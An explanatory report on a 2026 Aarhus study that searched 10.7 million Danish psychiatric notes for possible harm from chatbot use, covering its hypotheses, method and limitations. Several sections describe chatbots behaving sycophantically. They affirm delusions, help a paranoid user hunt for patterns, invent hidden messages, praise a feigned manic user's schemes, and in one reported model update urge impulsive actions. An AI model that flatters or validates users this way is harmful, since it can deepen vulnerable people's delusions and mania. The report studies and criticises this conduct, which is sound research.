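# The Aarhus study of chatbot use and worsening symptoms in Danish psychiatric patients

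## What is the Aarhus study, and what does a reader need to know first?

The Aarhus study is a search of psychiatric records for signs that AI chatbots such as ChatGPT had made patients worse. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, of Aarhus University and its hospital in Denmark, published it in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* in February 2026 as *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*. They searched 10.7 million clinical notes on 53,974 patients of the public psychiatric service in the Central Denmark Region and found 38 patients whose notes were compatible with harm from chatbot use, most commonly worsening delusions. The notes cannot establish that chatbots caused any of this harm, because the patients might have grown worse without them.

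Olsen and two colleagues set out to learn whether a large psychiatric service held any reports of "potentially harmful consequences" of chatbot use, meaning that it may have contributed to the symptoms staff recorded. They found 38 such patients, enough to show that these reports exist but a poor basis for estimating a rate. Petrova (2026) points out in *AI and mental health* that staff in this service do not routinely ask patients about their use of technology, so a case could surface only if chatbots happened to come up.

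The paper is a safer guide to the findings than Aarhus University's press statement, *New research*, which makes a bolder claim. The university opens the statement by saying the study shows that people with mental illness who use chatbots risk getting worse, and adds only further down that the researchers did not document a direct causal relationship.

### Psychosis, mania and obsessive-compulsive disorder

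Psychosis is a state in which a person has lost some contact with reality. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) treats it as a collection of symptoms that can occur in several illnesses. NIMH's *Understanding Psychosis* gives delusions and hallucinations as the typical symptoms. A hallucination is seeing or hearing something that other people do not. A student who hears a voice criticising her when she is alone in her room (a hallucination) and is certain that her flatmates are poisoning her food (a delusion) is psychotic in this sense. The illnesses include schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and severe depression, though some people have a psychotic episode and are never diagnosed with any of these.

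A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it. For example, a man may believe that a television newsreader is sending him private messages. When his sister points out that the whole country hears the same words, he answers that the newsreader chose them so that only he would understand. Clinicians often sort delusions by theme. A paranoid delusion concerns a threat, and Oxford Health's *Psychosis*, a page from an English health service, gives belief in a conspiracy to harm the person as a common example. A grandiose delusion concerns the person's own importance, such as a belief that God has chosen them as a messenger.

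Psychosis has no single cause. NIMH points to a mix of genetic risk, differences in brain development, and stress or trauma. It lists sleep deprivation, some prescription medicines, alcohol and drugs as other possible causes. NIMH cites estimates of 15 to 100 new cases a year per 100,000 people. In a region of 1.4 million, that is 210 to 1,400 people a year, even without chatbots. Once chatbots are widely used, some of these people will happen to be using one when they fall ill.

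Lumen Learning's *Depression and Related Disorders*, a textbook chapter, defines a manic episode as a distinct period of abnormally high, expansive or irritable mood with increased energy or activity. It lasts at least a week and is present most of the day, nearly every day, though any duration counts if the person needs to be hospitalized. A typical case is a woman who sleeps three hours a night for ten days, feels wonderful, talks too fast for her friends to follow and puts her savings into a business she thought of a few days earlier. Hypomania is the milder form. According to ColumbiaDoctors' *Bipolar Disorder*, a guide for patients, the mood must differ clearly from the person's usual one, and even a hypomanic episode can interfere with daily life. Mania or hypomania distinguishes bipolar disorder from depression. Mania can also include delusions, often grandiose ones, so a single note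 may describe both.

Obsessions and compulsions are symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). An obsession is a repeated thought, urge or mental image that causes anxiety, and a compulsion is a repetitive act that the person feels driven to perform in response. NIMH lists fear of contamination as a common obsession and repeated checking as a common compulsion. For example, a man in bed thinks he has left the front door unlocked. He gets up, finds it locked and lies down again, and the thought returns. Most people have done this once, but according to NIMH, people with OCD cannot control the thoughts or acts even when they know them to be excessive, and generally spend more than an hour a day on them. The act briefly relieves their anxiety but gives them no pleasure. Repeatedly asking for reassurance can serve the same purpose, and a chatbot will answer the same question at any hour,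 as many times as someone types it.

### AI chatbots and sycophancy

An AI chatbot generates its replies with a large language model, a mathematical system trained on vast amounts of text. The model calculates which words are likely to come next in the conversation, and the program displays them. The replies are fluent, often useful, and read as though a person had written them. Petrova reports that many users begin to treat the software as a conscious being. But a chatbot has not examined the user and has no information about the user's life beyond what somebody has typed or stored.

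Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user whatever the user says. Østergaard attributes it to companies tuning these systems on feedback from users, who tend to reward agreement. According to Scientific American, chatbots seldom challenge how a user frames an idea, which makes for a smooth product but may reinforce harmful patterns of thinking. Sycophancy usually does little harm, as when a chatbot praises a user's dull poem. But if the man with the newsreader types out his theory and the chatbot treats it as an insight, he gains what looks like an independent opinion in his favour, after his sister had disagreed with him.

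Many of the people most at risk of worsening symptoms turn to chatbots because they feel unwell. Fortune (2026) reported that millions of people now use chatbots for therapy-like conversations or emotional support, without the standardised clinical oversight that applies to medical devices and licensed clinicians. The label "AI psychosis" came from press coverage and refers to psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis, and it fits the Aarhus study badly because the 38 patients include people with eating disorders, suicidal thoughts and OCD as well as people with delusions.

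### Psychiatric care in the Central Denmark Region

Denmark has five regions, and each runs public hospitals. Petrova puts the population of the Central Denmark Region, which includes the city of Aarhus, at about 1.4 million. According to the European Social Network's *Regional Government of Central Denmark*, the regional government is responsible for specialist mental health care for children, adolescents and adults. Its Psychiatric Services provide inpatient, outpatient and emergency treatment.

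The system's records are unusually complete because Danish health care is universal and public, and the country has no private psychiatric hospitals. Perfalk, Damgaard and colleagues (2024) explain this when describing data from the same service in *Predicting involuntary admission following inpatient psychiatric treatment using machine learning*. A resident who needs hospital psychiatry will therefore almost always appear in the region's files. In a country where patients are spread across competing private providers, searching one provider's files would miss an unknown share of them.

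The records cover only people who had reached specialist psychiatric care. There were 53,974 of these patients, equal to roughly 4 per cent of the region's population. The records leave out people with mild depression who see only a family doctor, and people who become deluded but never seek help. The study is therefore about people with a known psychiatric problem, many of them seriously ill, and it offers little evidence about how chatbots affect users in general.

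Perfalk and colleagues list inpatient admissions, outpatient visits, home visits and telephone consultations as contacts. Staff document these contacts partly in free text, and Olsen and her co-authors searched those clinical notes. Free text matters more in psychiatry than in most of medicine because no blood test detects a delusion. The evidence for one is a description of what the patient said and did.

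*Lexical stability of psychiatric clinical notes from electronic health records* (Hansen, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2023), which Østergaard co-authored, gives a good idea of what these notes are like. It covers 14.8 million notes that staff of the same service wrote about 129,570 patients between January 2011 and November 2021. Each note has a label for its content, such as "current mental state", "current social state" or "medication". The notes averaged 71.5 tokens (words or punctuation marks), about the length of a short paragraph. Such notes mix what patients report about themselves with what staff observe, and a line about ChatGPT could be either. A patient's remark that the chatbot agreed with him is weaker evidence than a nurse's record of having read the exchange.

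The archive was too large for anyone to read in full. The Aarhus study covered 10.7 million notes, about 200 for each patient. If these were as long as the earlier notes, they held some 765 million words and punctuation marks. The researchers had to search by keyword and read only what the search returned.

Hansen and colleagues also found that the language of the notes stayed largely stable over the decade. They tracked measures including sentence complexity, readability and the use of 309 terms for psychiatric symptoms, and used an algorithm to look for abrupt shifts. It flagged 17 possible shifts among 2,988 data points, most of them due to the service dropping one type of note. The average note did grow steadily longer. The stable language is mildly reassuring for anyone following a topic through the archive, because staff were not constantly changing how they described illness. However,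 the analysis stops a year before ChatGPT was released, and it does not measure how readily staff came to write down a patient's use of a new technology.

### From ChatGPT's launch to the published paper

The Aarhus study covers notes written from 1 September 2022 to 12 June 2025. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so notes from the first three months could not mention it, and patients could have used it only in the remaining thirty months or so. Mentions of ChatGPT therefore had to start at zero and rise as more people used it, whether or not it harmed anyone. Aarhus University reports a clear increase over time in entries that mention potentially harmful use, and Østergaard attributes part of that increase to growing awareness among the staff who write the notes.

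The notes end in mid-2025, so they cover only the chatbot versions patients had used by then. Companies revise their chatbots every few months, and these notes can't show whether later versions are more or less likely to go along with a delusion.

In November 2025, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard posted the paper as a preprint, a version made public before a journal has accepted it. A journal published it in February 2026. It is a brief report, a short format for early or limited findings, and its subtitle is "early data from a large psychiatric service system". The study had no external funding.

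Østergaard, the study's senior researcher, warned in a 2023 editorial that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to them, and by 2025 he was publicly calling for research. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, an interview from before the study appeared, he said he was personally "quite certain that there is a causal relationship", but called his own opinion uninteresting until someone had tested it. He therefore held this view before the search, but he was open about it, and the staff who wrote the notes were recording ordinary care, not collecting evidence for his hypothesis.

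Until then, nearly all the evidence had come from news media and online forums. Petrova recalls the widely reported case of a man who talked to a chatbot for up to sixteen hours a day and came to believe he was living in a simulation. In the 2025 interview, Aarhus University recounted two cases that ended in death. In the first, reported by *Rolling Stone*, a 35-year-old man with severe mental illness believed he had met a sentient being called Juliet in ChatGPT, and later that OpenAI had cut him off from her. In the second, reported by *The Wall Street Journal*, the chatbot appears to have confirmed a 56-year-old man's paranoid beliefs about the people around him. Østergaard said these were probably the most extreme cases in the press and that such outcomes are very rare.

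In October 2025, reviewers writing in Psychiatric Times said they knew of no systematic monitoring of chatbot harms or research on them. They had compiled their own list of adverse effects by searching academic databases, news media and technology journalism. The Aarhus preprint appeared about six weeks later.

Reporters can interview relatives and sometimes read months of chat logs, which gives a far fuller picture of a conversation than a line in a hospital record. But they choose cases for their drama and cannot examine the patient. Østergaard argued that the field had to "move beyond just having stories from the press" to descriptions by clinicians who could assess the symptoms and their connection to the chatbot. The Aarhus records partly provide this. Someone with clinical training met each patient and judged the chatbot worth mentioning, but usually in a note about something else,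 and without trying to establish what the chatbot had contributed.

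## Why did Østergaard expect chatbots to feed delusions?

Østergaard told Aarhus University that after trying ChatGPT and similar programs, he had a "gut feeling" that they could be risky for people prone to delusions. He explained his reasons in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's launch. The editorial was an opinion piece and included no patients or data. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, notes that there were no verified cases at the time.

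Østergaard worried about AI that converses with patients, but he did not oppose using AI in psychiatry. According to Dolan, Østergaard's group trained an algorithm on the records of 24,449 Danish patients to predict who would develop schizophrenia or bipolar disorder within five years. Of every 100 patients it flagged as high-risk, about 13 later received one of those diagnoses.

### The 2023 argument

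Østergaard's main argument was that chatbots might fuel delusions in people already prone to psychosis by causing cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two thoughts that clash. Psychology Today's *Can AI Chatbots Worsen Psychosis and Cause Delusions?* (2025) quotes his observation that correspondence with a chatbot is "so realistic that one easily gets the impression" of a real person at the other end, yet the user knows it is a machine.

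It is less obvious how such a clash would turn into a delusion. Perhaps the user resolves it by deciding that somebody really is there. A 2026 paper, *Speaking to no one*, develops a similar idea under the name "ontological dissonance". It proposes that a vulnerable or isolated user may come to see the chatbot as a being that someone is holding back or silencing, because that is easier to bear than thinking that nobody is there. The man in *Rolling Stone*'s report who believed that OpenAI had cut him off from "Juliet" fits this description well. But the paper is also theoretical, and it acknowledges that most users live with the discrepancy without trouble.

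People with psychosis may find it harder. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a review of possible mechanisms, describes research that links delusions to "overmentalizing", an exaggerated tendency to see intentions behind what others do. Someone with this tendency may read intent into a fluent reply more readily than other users.

Østergaard also pointed to how hard chatbots are to understand. A user who accepts that a chatbot is a program may still wonder how it can answer so well. Few people can explain this, and Østergaard wrote that the lack of an explanation leaves "ample room for speculation" and paranoia. A suspicious person could imagine that someone is secretly operating the chatbot.

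He illustrated the risk with invented patients. One is convinced that a foreign intelligence agency is using the chatbot to spy on him. Another has stayed up all night with the chatbot, worked out a plan to save the planet by cutting carbon emissions, and just emailed it to Al Gore. A third finds a personal message in the wording of the chatbot's answers and is not allowed to reveal it.

In the spying example, the delusion is about the chatbot, much as it might be about a television newsreader, so the chatbot does not have to agree with anything. The carbon plan is different because the user and the chatbot produced it together over a night of conversation.

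The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients in different decades have believed that radio, television or online platforms were sending them targeted messages, and it treats chatbots as another example. It acknowledges that a fluent, responsive system may seem more personal or authoritative than a broadcast. If that is the only difference, chatbots would change what delusions are about without making anyone more ill. The 2023 argument doesn't really answer this objection. Dissonance and opacity can explain why a person's suspicions might focus on a chatbot, but they don't explain nearly as well why the person would get worse.

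### From guesswork to emerging cases

In August 2025, Østergaard published a second editorial, "Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases", in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*, which later published the Aarhus study. By then he had received many messages from chatbot users, journalists and especially relatives. According to Dolan, they described very long chat sessions in which unusual ideas became false convictions. Monthly views of the 2023 editorial had also risen from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025.

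The letters are better evidence than the page views, because a wife or a brother may have watched the change happen and can describe what the person was like before. But people write to Østergaard because their experience seems to match his published warning, and those whose relatives fell ill without using a chatbot have no reason to write. The page views show little beyond public interest. *Rolling Stone* published stories about chatbot-inspired spiritual delusions in May, *The New York Times* and the online magazine Futurism followed soon after, and their readers would naturally look up the psychiatrist who had predicted such delusions.

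The Decoder's *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks* reports that Østergaard saw 25 April 2025 as a turning point. On that day, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The company said the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic" and that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later, citing safety concerns.

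The episode shows that how much a chatbot flatters users depends on design choices, and that a company can change this within days. But the three-day update cannot explain most of the reported cases. Augustin and colleagues mention a press report of a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who talked to a chatbot for more than 300 hours, far longer than three days. If sycophancy contributed to cases like his, ChatGPT's ordinary level before and after the update must have been enough.

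Østergaard's second editorial focused on sycophancy. He wrote that users may perceive chatbots as "belief-confirmers" that reinforce false beliefs "in an isolated environment", without correction from other people. This seems to have been a change of emphasis more than a new theory, since Dolan's summary suggests that he had already mentioned chatbots confirming far-fetched ideas in 2023.

The user's isolation matters as much as the chatbot's agreement. The writer of the Psychology Today column had argued in 2016 that the internet was already weakening an old safeguard. A century ago, a person with a very strange belief might search an entire town and find nobody who shared it, but an internet user could find support with a click. A chatbot user doesn't have to search at all, or deal with other believers who might have strange ideas of their own and disagree with his.

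This version of the hypothesis is stronger than the 2023 one because it gives a reason why a person might get worse, and because it depends on a property of chatbots that researchers can measure and vary.

### How the loop would work

The proposed process is a loop between the user and the chatbot. Suppose a woman finds it odd that delivery vans often stop outside her building, and she mentions it to a chatbot. The chatbot praises her for being observant and offers several explanations, including that someone may be watching the address. The next evening she returns with a list of number plates and asks who is watching her. The chatbot assumes she is being watched and helps her look for patterns in the list. She is now more certain than she was the day before, and her next message will build on that certainty.

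Each round happens only if the chatbot confirms the idea, the woman gives that confirmation some weight, nobody else talks her out of it, and she returns with a stronger version. A friend who heard about the vans every night would eventually get tired or irritated, or say he was worried about her. Augustin and colleagues point out that a chatbot has no such limit and may go on exploring a troubling idea indefinitely.

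They also doubt that chatbots feed delusions only by agreeing with users. In their own version, the "amplification spiral", chatbots also tend to mirror the user's vocabulary and style, which probably builds trust, and produce new material that fits the user's history and ideas. In a case they cite from the press, a man asked ChatGPT to scan a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. It reportedly found references to his mother, his former girlfriend and intelligence agencies, so it supplied the messages instead of only agreeing that they existed. The three authors present the spiral as a hypothesis and say that little is known about the exact mechanisms.

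Østergaard connected the loop to Bayesian accounts of psychosis. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* explains the general theory of learning behind these accounts. The brain uses prior beliefs to predict what it will sense. A mismatch between the prediction and what it senses is an error signal, which leads the brain to revise the belief. The more reliable it takes the new information to be, compared with the old belief, the more it revises. In these accounts, a delusion forms when that weighting goes wrong. According to Dolan, Østergaard had in mind people who give too much weight to evidence that confirms a belief and too little to evidence against it.

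Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the danger easier to see. In its simplest form it reads:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the belief is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the woman with the vans starts by thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that someone is watching her, which is odds of 1 to 19. She treats the chatbot as a sensible adviser, twice as likely to agree with a true suspicion as with a false one. Each agreement doubles her odds. Her estimate of the chance that she is being watched rises to about 10 per cent after one agreement, 63 per cent after five and 98 per cent after ten.

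Her arithmetic is right, but she has assumed that the chatbot is more likely to agree with a true suspicion than with a false one. A chatbot that agrees with everything is equally likely to agree with either, so the fraction in the formula is 1, and after ten agreements she should still think her suspicion 5 per cent likely. She has also counted ten answers from the same chatbot as if ten different people had looked into the matter.

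The woman in this example need not be ill. Anyone who gives too much weight to a flatterer's agreement can end up confidently wrong, and the calculation alone would predict far more deluded users than anyone has reported. Østergaard's hypothesis concerns people who are already vulnerable. Part of that vulnerability may be the "jumping-to-conclusions" bias that Augustin and colleagues describe, a tendency in psychosis to decide quickly on little evidence. If the woman thought the chatbot was five times as likely to agree with a true suspicion as with a false one, she would be 87 per cent sure of hers after only three replies.

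The model also leaves out the resistance to contrary evidence that separates a delusion from a confident mistake. The loop may better describe how a belief grows than why it persists.

### The separate hypothesis about mania

Later in 2025, Østergaard published another editorial, this one about mania. Some of the people in the press reports on delusions had sounded manic to him, with delusions as one part of the episode. He thought chatbots probably affect mania differently, acting more directly on mood and energy and less through false beliefs.

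He proposed four mechanisms:

- The chatbot reinforces the user's elated mood and high self-esteem.
- It keeps pace with racing thoughts and constant talk, where a human listener would fall behind.
- It fuels hypersexuality, the greatly increased sexual interest that some people have during mania.
- It costs the user sleep, because it is available all night.

Østergaard compared the overall effect to emotion contagion, in which one person picks up another's mood. The chatbot would mirror the user's elation, perhaps amplifying it a little.

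Lost sleep is probably the most plausible of the four. It requires only that the person stays up writing to the chatbot, whatever the chatbot writes back, and NIMH already lists sleep deprivation as a possible cause of psychosis. It is also the least specific to chatbots, since people can stay up all night playing video games or gambling online. Lost sleep is hard to separate from the illness, because people in a manic episode sleep little anyway.

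Østergaard opened a new account on the free version of ChatGPT and pretended to be at least hypomanic to see how it would respond. By its third reply, it was telling him he had "absolutely earned that thrill". It followed him from one subject to the next and asked for his next big idea. When he said he wanted to pursue a waitress he had been flirting with during a family dinner, it helped him write a text message to her. It also named and wrote a pitch for his company, which would sell a cryptocurrency whose value responded to the positions of the planets.

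He then stopped pretending and asked whether ChatGPT could see the problem. The reply listed the reinforcement of manic or grandiose thinking, emotional dependence, encouragement of risky behaviour and the blurring of fantasy and action, and it recommended professional help for anyone with such symptoms. Østergaard thought the answer was accurate and relevant, though he noticed that it also flattered him for raising the issue. He wondered whether a chatbot could check its own conversations this way without being asked. ChatGPT described the risk well, but only after he asked, which suggests that the problem was not a lack of information about mania.

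Østergaard acknowledged that his test was weak, because it was a single correspondence that he had started to prove a point, and he might have led the chatbot on. He still thought the chatbot's tone was more likely than not typical of what people with bipolar disorder might encounter.

The conversation supports some parts of the hypothesis better than others. It shows that ChatGPT could match and praise an apparently manic user, at least once. The message to the waitress is weaker evidence, because ChatGPT was helping with a plan the user already had. The conversation provided no evidence about sleep, except that the chat could have gone on all night. And because the user was a healthy psychiatrist playing a part, it could not show whether replies like these make anyone's mania worse.

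### Three kinds of research, and what would count against the hypothesis

Østergaard asked for three kinds of research. He wanted case reports, in which clinicians examine a patient and, with the patient's consent, describe how delusions arose or worsened alongside chatbot use. He also wanted in-depth interviews with people who had experienced this, partly to get better ideas about how chatbots might feed delusions. His most ambitious proposal was for experiments that measure changes in volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity while they use a chatbot. Dolan adds that some of these experiments would vary how readily the chatbot agrees.

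The Aarhus study is none of these. It was a search of patient records, so the researchers could not question patients or compare a delusion with the chat that might have fed it. It does have one advantage over the messages in Østergaard's inbox, because the patients had not come forward in response to his warning. The study fits better with the wider list in *Chatbot psychosis*, an editorial by Kumari and Otermans (2026) that asks for observational studies as well as experiments and careful clinical assessment. Kumari and Otermans go further than the evidence when they write that the phenomenon is "no longer just a hypothesis", since they rely largely on press reports and personal accounts and say in the same piece that its mechanisms still await proper research.

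Østergaard was "quite certain" of a causal link but insisted that the hypothesis had to be tested empirically. When the record search found 38 patients, he said that the result "supports our hypothesis". The support is modest, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and so finding no patients would hardly have counted against the hypothesis.

The hypothesis is about people prone to psychosis or mania, so the millions of users who have no trouble with chatbots are not evidence against it. An experiment would be a better test. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers with mildly unusual beliefs to a chatbot that agrees with them or one that gently questions them. If both groups ended up equally convinced of their beliefs, that would be evidence against the sycophancy loop, although the older idea about dissonance might still hold. Ethics committees would probably not approve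 the same experiment on acutely psychotic people, so it would remain uncertain whether the result applies to the patients who matter most.

The order of events could also count against Østergaard's hypothesis. It could be checked by comparing the dates in chat logs with relatives' accounts, since relatives can often say when they first noticed a change. If delusions were usually fully formed before heavy chatbot use began, the use would look more like a symptom than a cause. This is a serious possibility for mania in particular, because someone who is sleeping little and full of ideas has both the time and the urge to type. The chatbot could still worsen an existing episode, but would not have started it.

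Clinicians could also compare patients whose delusions developed in conversation with a chatbot to similar patients whose delusions concern television or the neighbours. If the two groups were equally ill and recovered equally fast, that would support the view that the latest technology simply supplies the content of each generation's delusions.

Figures for whole populations are a less sensitive test, because NIMH's estimates of new cases vary so widely that a small effect could easily go unnoticed. A large effect would be hard to believe, though, if the number of people with a first psychotic episode stayed flat while chatbot use spread.

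## How did the researchers search ten million notes for chatbot use?

Olsen and her co-authors had a computer search the notes for mentions of chatbots, and two of them then read everything it found. Østergaard's group had used much the same method on the same service's records, first for the COVID-19 pandemic and then for Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

### From 10.7 million notes to 181

The researchers started with every patient who had any contact with the region's psychiatric service between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025. They did not select patients by age, diagnosis or known chatbot use. The median age was 27, and a quarter of the patients were 17 or younger.

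They then searched all 10,712,856 of these patients' notes from the period for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", ignoring capitalization. To catch misspellings, they also searched for ten variants of each word. Those for "chatbot" included "chat bot", "chattbot" and "chatpot", and those for "ChatGPT" included "Chat GPT", "ChatJPT" and "ChatGPT3".

The researchers asked ChatGPT for the 20 most likely misspellings or variations of the two words, ten for each, that could arise from spelling errors, typos or misunderstandings. This is a sensible use of a chatbot. A bad suggestion does little damage, since a spelling that nobody uses won't match any notes.

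The list has some gaps, though. "ChatGBT" appears twice, which leaves 21 different search terms instead of 22, unless one of the two is a misprint. The list includes "Chat GTP" but not "ChatGTP", even though swapping the last two letters is an easy mistake to make. The prompt also did not mention that the notes were in Danish. The researchers could have avoided most of these problems by searching for any word within one or two keystrokes of "ChatGPT".

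ChatGPT was the only product the researchers searched for by name. They said they chose it because it dominated the market and because they had the impression that its name had become a general word for chatbots, in Denmark as elsewhere.

The search returned 181 notes, about one in every 59,000, concerning 126 patients. Their median age was 28 and 51 per cent were female, similar to the service's patients as a whole. The notes were not necessarily about ChatGPT or similar tools. "Chatbox" can mean the message window on a website, and a "chatbot" may be a bank's automated help service, so somebody had to read the notes to check what each term referred to.

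### How two readers judged the notes

Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each assessed the 181 notes independently. Their written instruction was to look for notes in which chatbot use *potentially contributes* to psychopathology, meaning psychiatric symptoms. It gave these examples:

- The chatbot stimulates a patient's delusions, or the delusions are about the chatbot.
- The chatbot stimulates mania.
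- A patient with OCD uses it for checking.
- A patient with an eating disorder uses it to focus excessively on calories.
- A patient asks it about suicide methods.

The result of 38 depends heavily on this wording, which is easy to satisfy. A note could qualify without stating that the patient had become worse, as long as the reader thought the chatbot might have contributed. Some of the examples do not require the chatbot to have done anything harmful. If a patient asked about suicide methods and the chatbot refused and gave a helpline number, the question alone would seem to meet the criterion.

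Suppose a nurse wrote that a patient with OCD "asks ChatGPT every night whether the stove can catch fire when it is off". This would count as checking. A note that a patient "has used ChatGPT to write a job application" would not count. A note that read "talks to ChatGPT a lot, sleeps badly" would be harder to judge, because the patient might be manic and up all night with the chatbot, or lonely and awake for some other reason. The readers would have to decide from the rest of the note.

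Where the two disagreed or were in doubt, they discussed the note until they reached a consensus. The article doesn't report how often they had agreed beforehand, which would have shown how clear the criteria were in practice. Raw agreement can mislead, because two readers who each picked 30 per cent of the notes at random would still agree on 58 per cent of them (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Researchers therefore usually report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and it would have been useful here with 181 notes and a criterion as loose as "potentially contributes". Both readers had also co-written the study and knew its hypothesis. It would have been hard to hide from them what the notes were about, but a third reader from outside the group could have checked their decisions.

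After discussion, they judged that notes on 38 of the 126 patients (30 per cent) were compatible with harm. They counted patients rather than notes, so a patient whose chatbot use came up at five appointments counted only once. The notes on the other 88 patients did not meet the criterion, and many described practical or apparently helpful uses.

Finally, the two readers gave each case one label for its dominant type of symptom, such as delusions or an eating disorder. They again worked separately, then settled doubtful cases together. Using one label kept the categories from overlapping but hid combinations of symptoms. For example, a manic patient who believed that ChatGPT had chosen him to save the world would be counted under mania or delusions, but not both.

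### The same method in a pandemic and a war

Rohde, Jefsen and colleagues (2020), in *Psychiatric Symptoms Related to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, searched the notes on 14,561 adult patients from 1 February to 23 March 2020. They searched for six words, including "corona", "virus" and "contaminate", and accepted compound words containing any of the six. Denmark confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 26 February and announced a lockdown on 11 March.

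These words were so common that the search returned 11,072 notes. Most were about logistics, such as moving an appointment to the telephone. Two readers divided the notes between them and marked each as irrelevant, possible or relevant, then both reread the 695 possible ones. This left 1,357 notes on 918 patients with symptoms that seemed related to the pandemic, mostly anxiety. A companion search of the notes on patients under 18 found 94 more, according to *The mental health impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of research on people with depression, anxiety and stress-related disorders.

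Rohde and his co-authors had to separate illness from ordinary worry, since nearly everyone was worried in March 2020. They looked at qualifiers, such as "very worried" rather than "somewhat worried", and at whether a stable patient had become worse than usual. They also considered the patient's circumstances, because fear of infection was reasonable in somebody with severe asthma but could be a symptom in somebody with OCD. The published instruction for the chatbot study has no comparable rule for telling heavy but ordinary use from use that worsens an illness.

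Two years later, Østergaard, Rohde and Jefsen (2022), in *Deterioration of patients with mental disorders in Denmark*, searched 567,647 notes from 1 January to 8 March 2022 for the string "ukrain", with anything before or after it. They found 502 hits on 369 patients. Two of them read 100 of the matching notes, chosen at random, and judged that 62 described a worsening likely due to the war in Ukraine. Anxiety was the most common type, at 29 per cent, but 11 per cent involved delusions or hallucinations.

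| | COVID-19 | Ukraine | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 7 weeks | 10 weeks | 33 months |
| Notes searched | 412,804 | 567,647 | 10,712,856 |
| Notes with a search term | 11,072 | 502 | 181 |
| Roughly one note in | 37 | 1,100 | 59,000 |
| Notes read | all | 100 at random | all |
| Test for inclusion | symptoms plausibly related to the pandemic | worsening likely attributable to the war | use potentially contributes to symptoms |
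| Judged to meet the test | 918 patients | 58 of the 94 patients sampled | 38 of 126 patients |

The last row can't be used to compare how harmful the three things were, because the tests differ. "Likely attributable", the test in the Ukraine study, is stricter than "potentially contributes", and applying it to the chatbot notes would probably have identified fewer than 38 patients.

This kind of search suits a sudden new exposure because the records already exist. Nobody has to design a questionnaire or recruit patients, and staff wrote the notes without knowing that anyone would study them for this purpose. The search is also fast. Rohde and his co-authors posted their results on 26 April 2020, about a month after the last note they covered, and offered colleagues three questions to start conversations with patients about the pandemic. It also helps that a new word such as "COVID" hardly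 appears in older notes, so those notes provide a baseline.

The Ukraine study's evidence rested mostly on timing. Mentions of the country rose sharply after 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion. In Aarhus University's *The war in Ukraine impacts patients with mental disorders*, Østergaard said that researchers could not run a randomised trial of war, but that the "clear temporal association" suggested a real effect. He and his co-authors warned readers not to take the number of cases at face value, but to look at how steeply it rose when the war began.

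Patients took up ChatGPT gradually, so a gradual rise in notes can't show whether chatbots were causing harm or more patients were just using them. The sudden jump in notes in February 2022 had made it possible to separate the effects of the war from problems patients already had in January. Olsen and her co-authors used the same method without this before-and-after comparison, its main strength, but they could still find out whether the service's files contained any reports of possible harm from chatbot use.

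### What the search missed

In the Ukraine study, Østergaard and his co-authors chose a narrow search so that most of the hits would be relevant, accepting that they would miss some relevant notes. Olsen and her co-authors also describe their own search as quite narrow and list this among their study's limitations.

Most obviously, the search would miss a note that mentioned only another product, such as Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, or Replika or Character.AI, where users talk to artificial companions. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025), in *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, give some idea of how common the use of other products is. They surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries, including Denmark, in June and July 2025, just as the study's notes end. On average, 34 per cent had used a generative AI system in the past week and 22 per cent had used ChatGPT, so about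 a third of the weekly users had used only other systems.

That third probably overstates the loss. Copilot and Meta's chatbot are built into popular software, and psychiatric staff are unlikely to record that a patient asked one of them to fix an email. If the researchers are right that "ChatGPT" has become a generic name, a nurse may also write it for whatever chatbot the patient was using.

The companion services matter more for their purpose than for their numbers. People go to them for company, often for long conversations, and a search for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" is worst at finding that kind of use.

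Staff may also have used more general words that the search terms would miss, such as "AI" or "kunstig intelligens", the Danish for artificial intelligence. Some broader searches would have returned irrelevant notes. A search for the letters "ai" anywhere in a word would return every note containing "mail", and "replika" is also the ordinary Danish word for a replica. But a search for "AI" as a separate word would have been manageable.

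*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a later American study, suggests how much such terms can add. Researchers searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee with keywords that included "AI" as well as "ChatGPT". They identified 28 patients with what they called AI psychosis. "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for 15 of them (53.6 per cent), and other keywords found the remaining 13. The Danish list also had "chatbot", which might have found some of those 13, so the shorter list would have missed at most 13 of the Tennessee patients.

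The search may also have missed some forms of the word "chatbot". Danish attaches "the" to the end of a noun, so "the chatbot" is "chatbotten", and the plural can be "chatbotter" or "chatbots". A search for whole words only would miss all three. The Ukraine study explicitly allowed for endings and the COVID-19 study for compounds, and Olsen and her co-authors say that they followed the same method, so their search may have done the same. Their list includes "ChatGPT3", which would be unnecessary if the search accepted any word containing "ChatGPT". This is only weak evidence that they searched for whole words, because the list also repeats "ChatGBT", which suggests that they used it much as ChatGPT had produced it.

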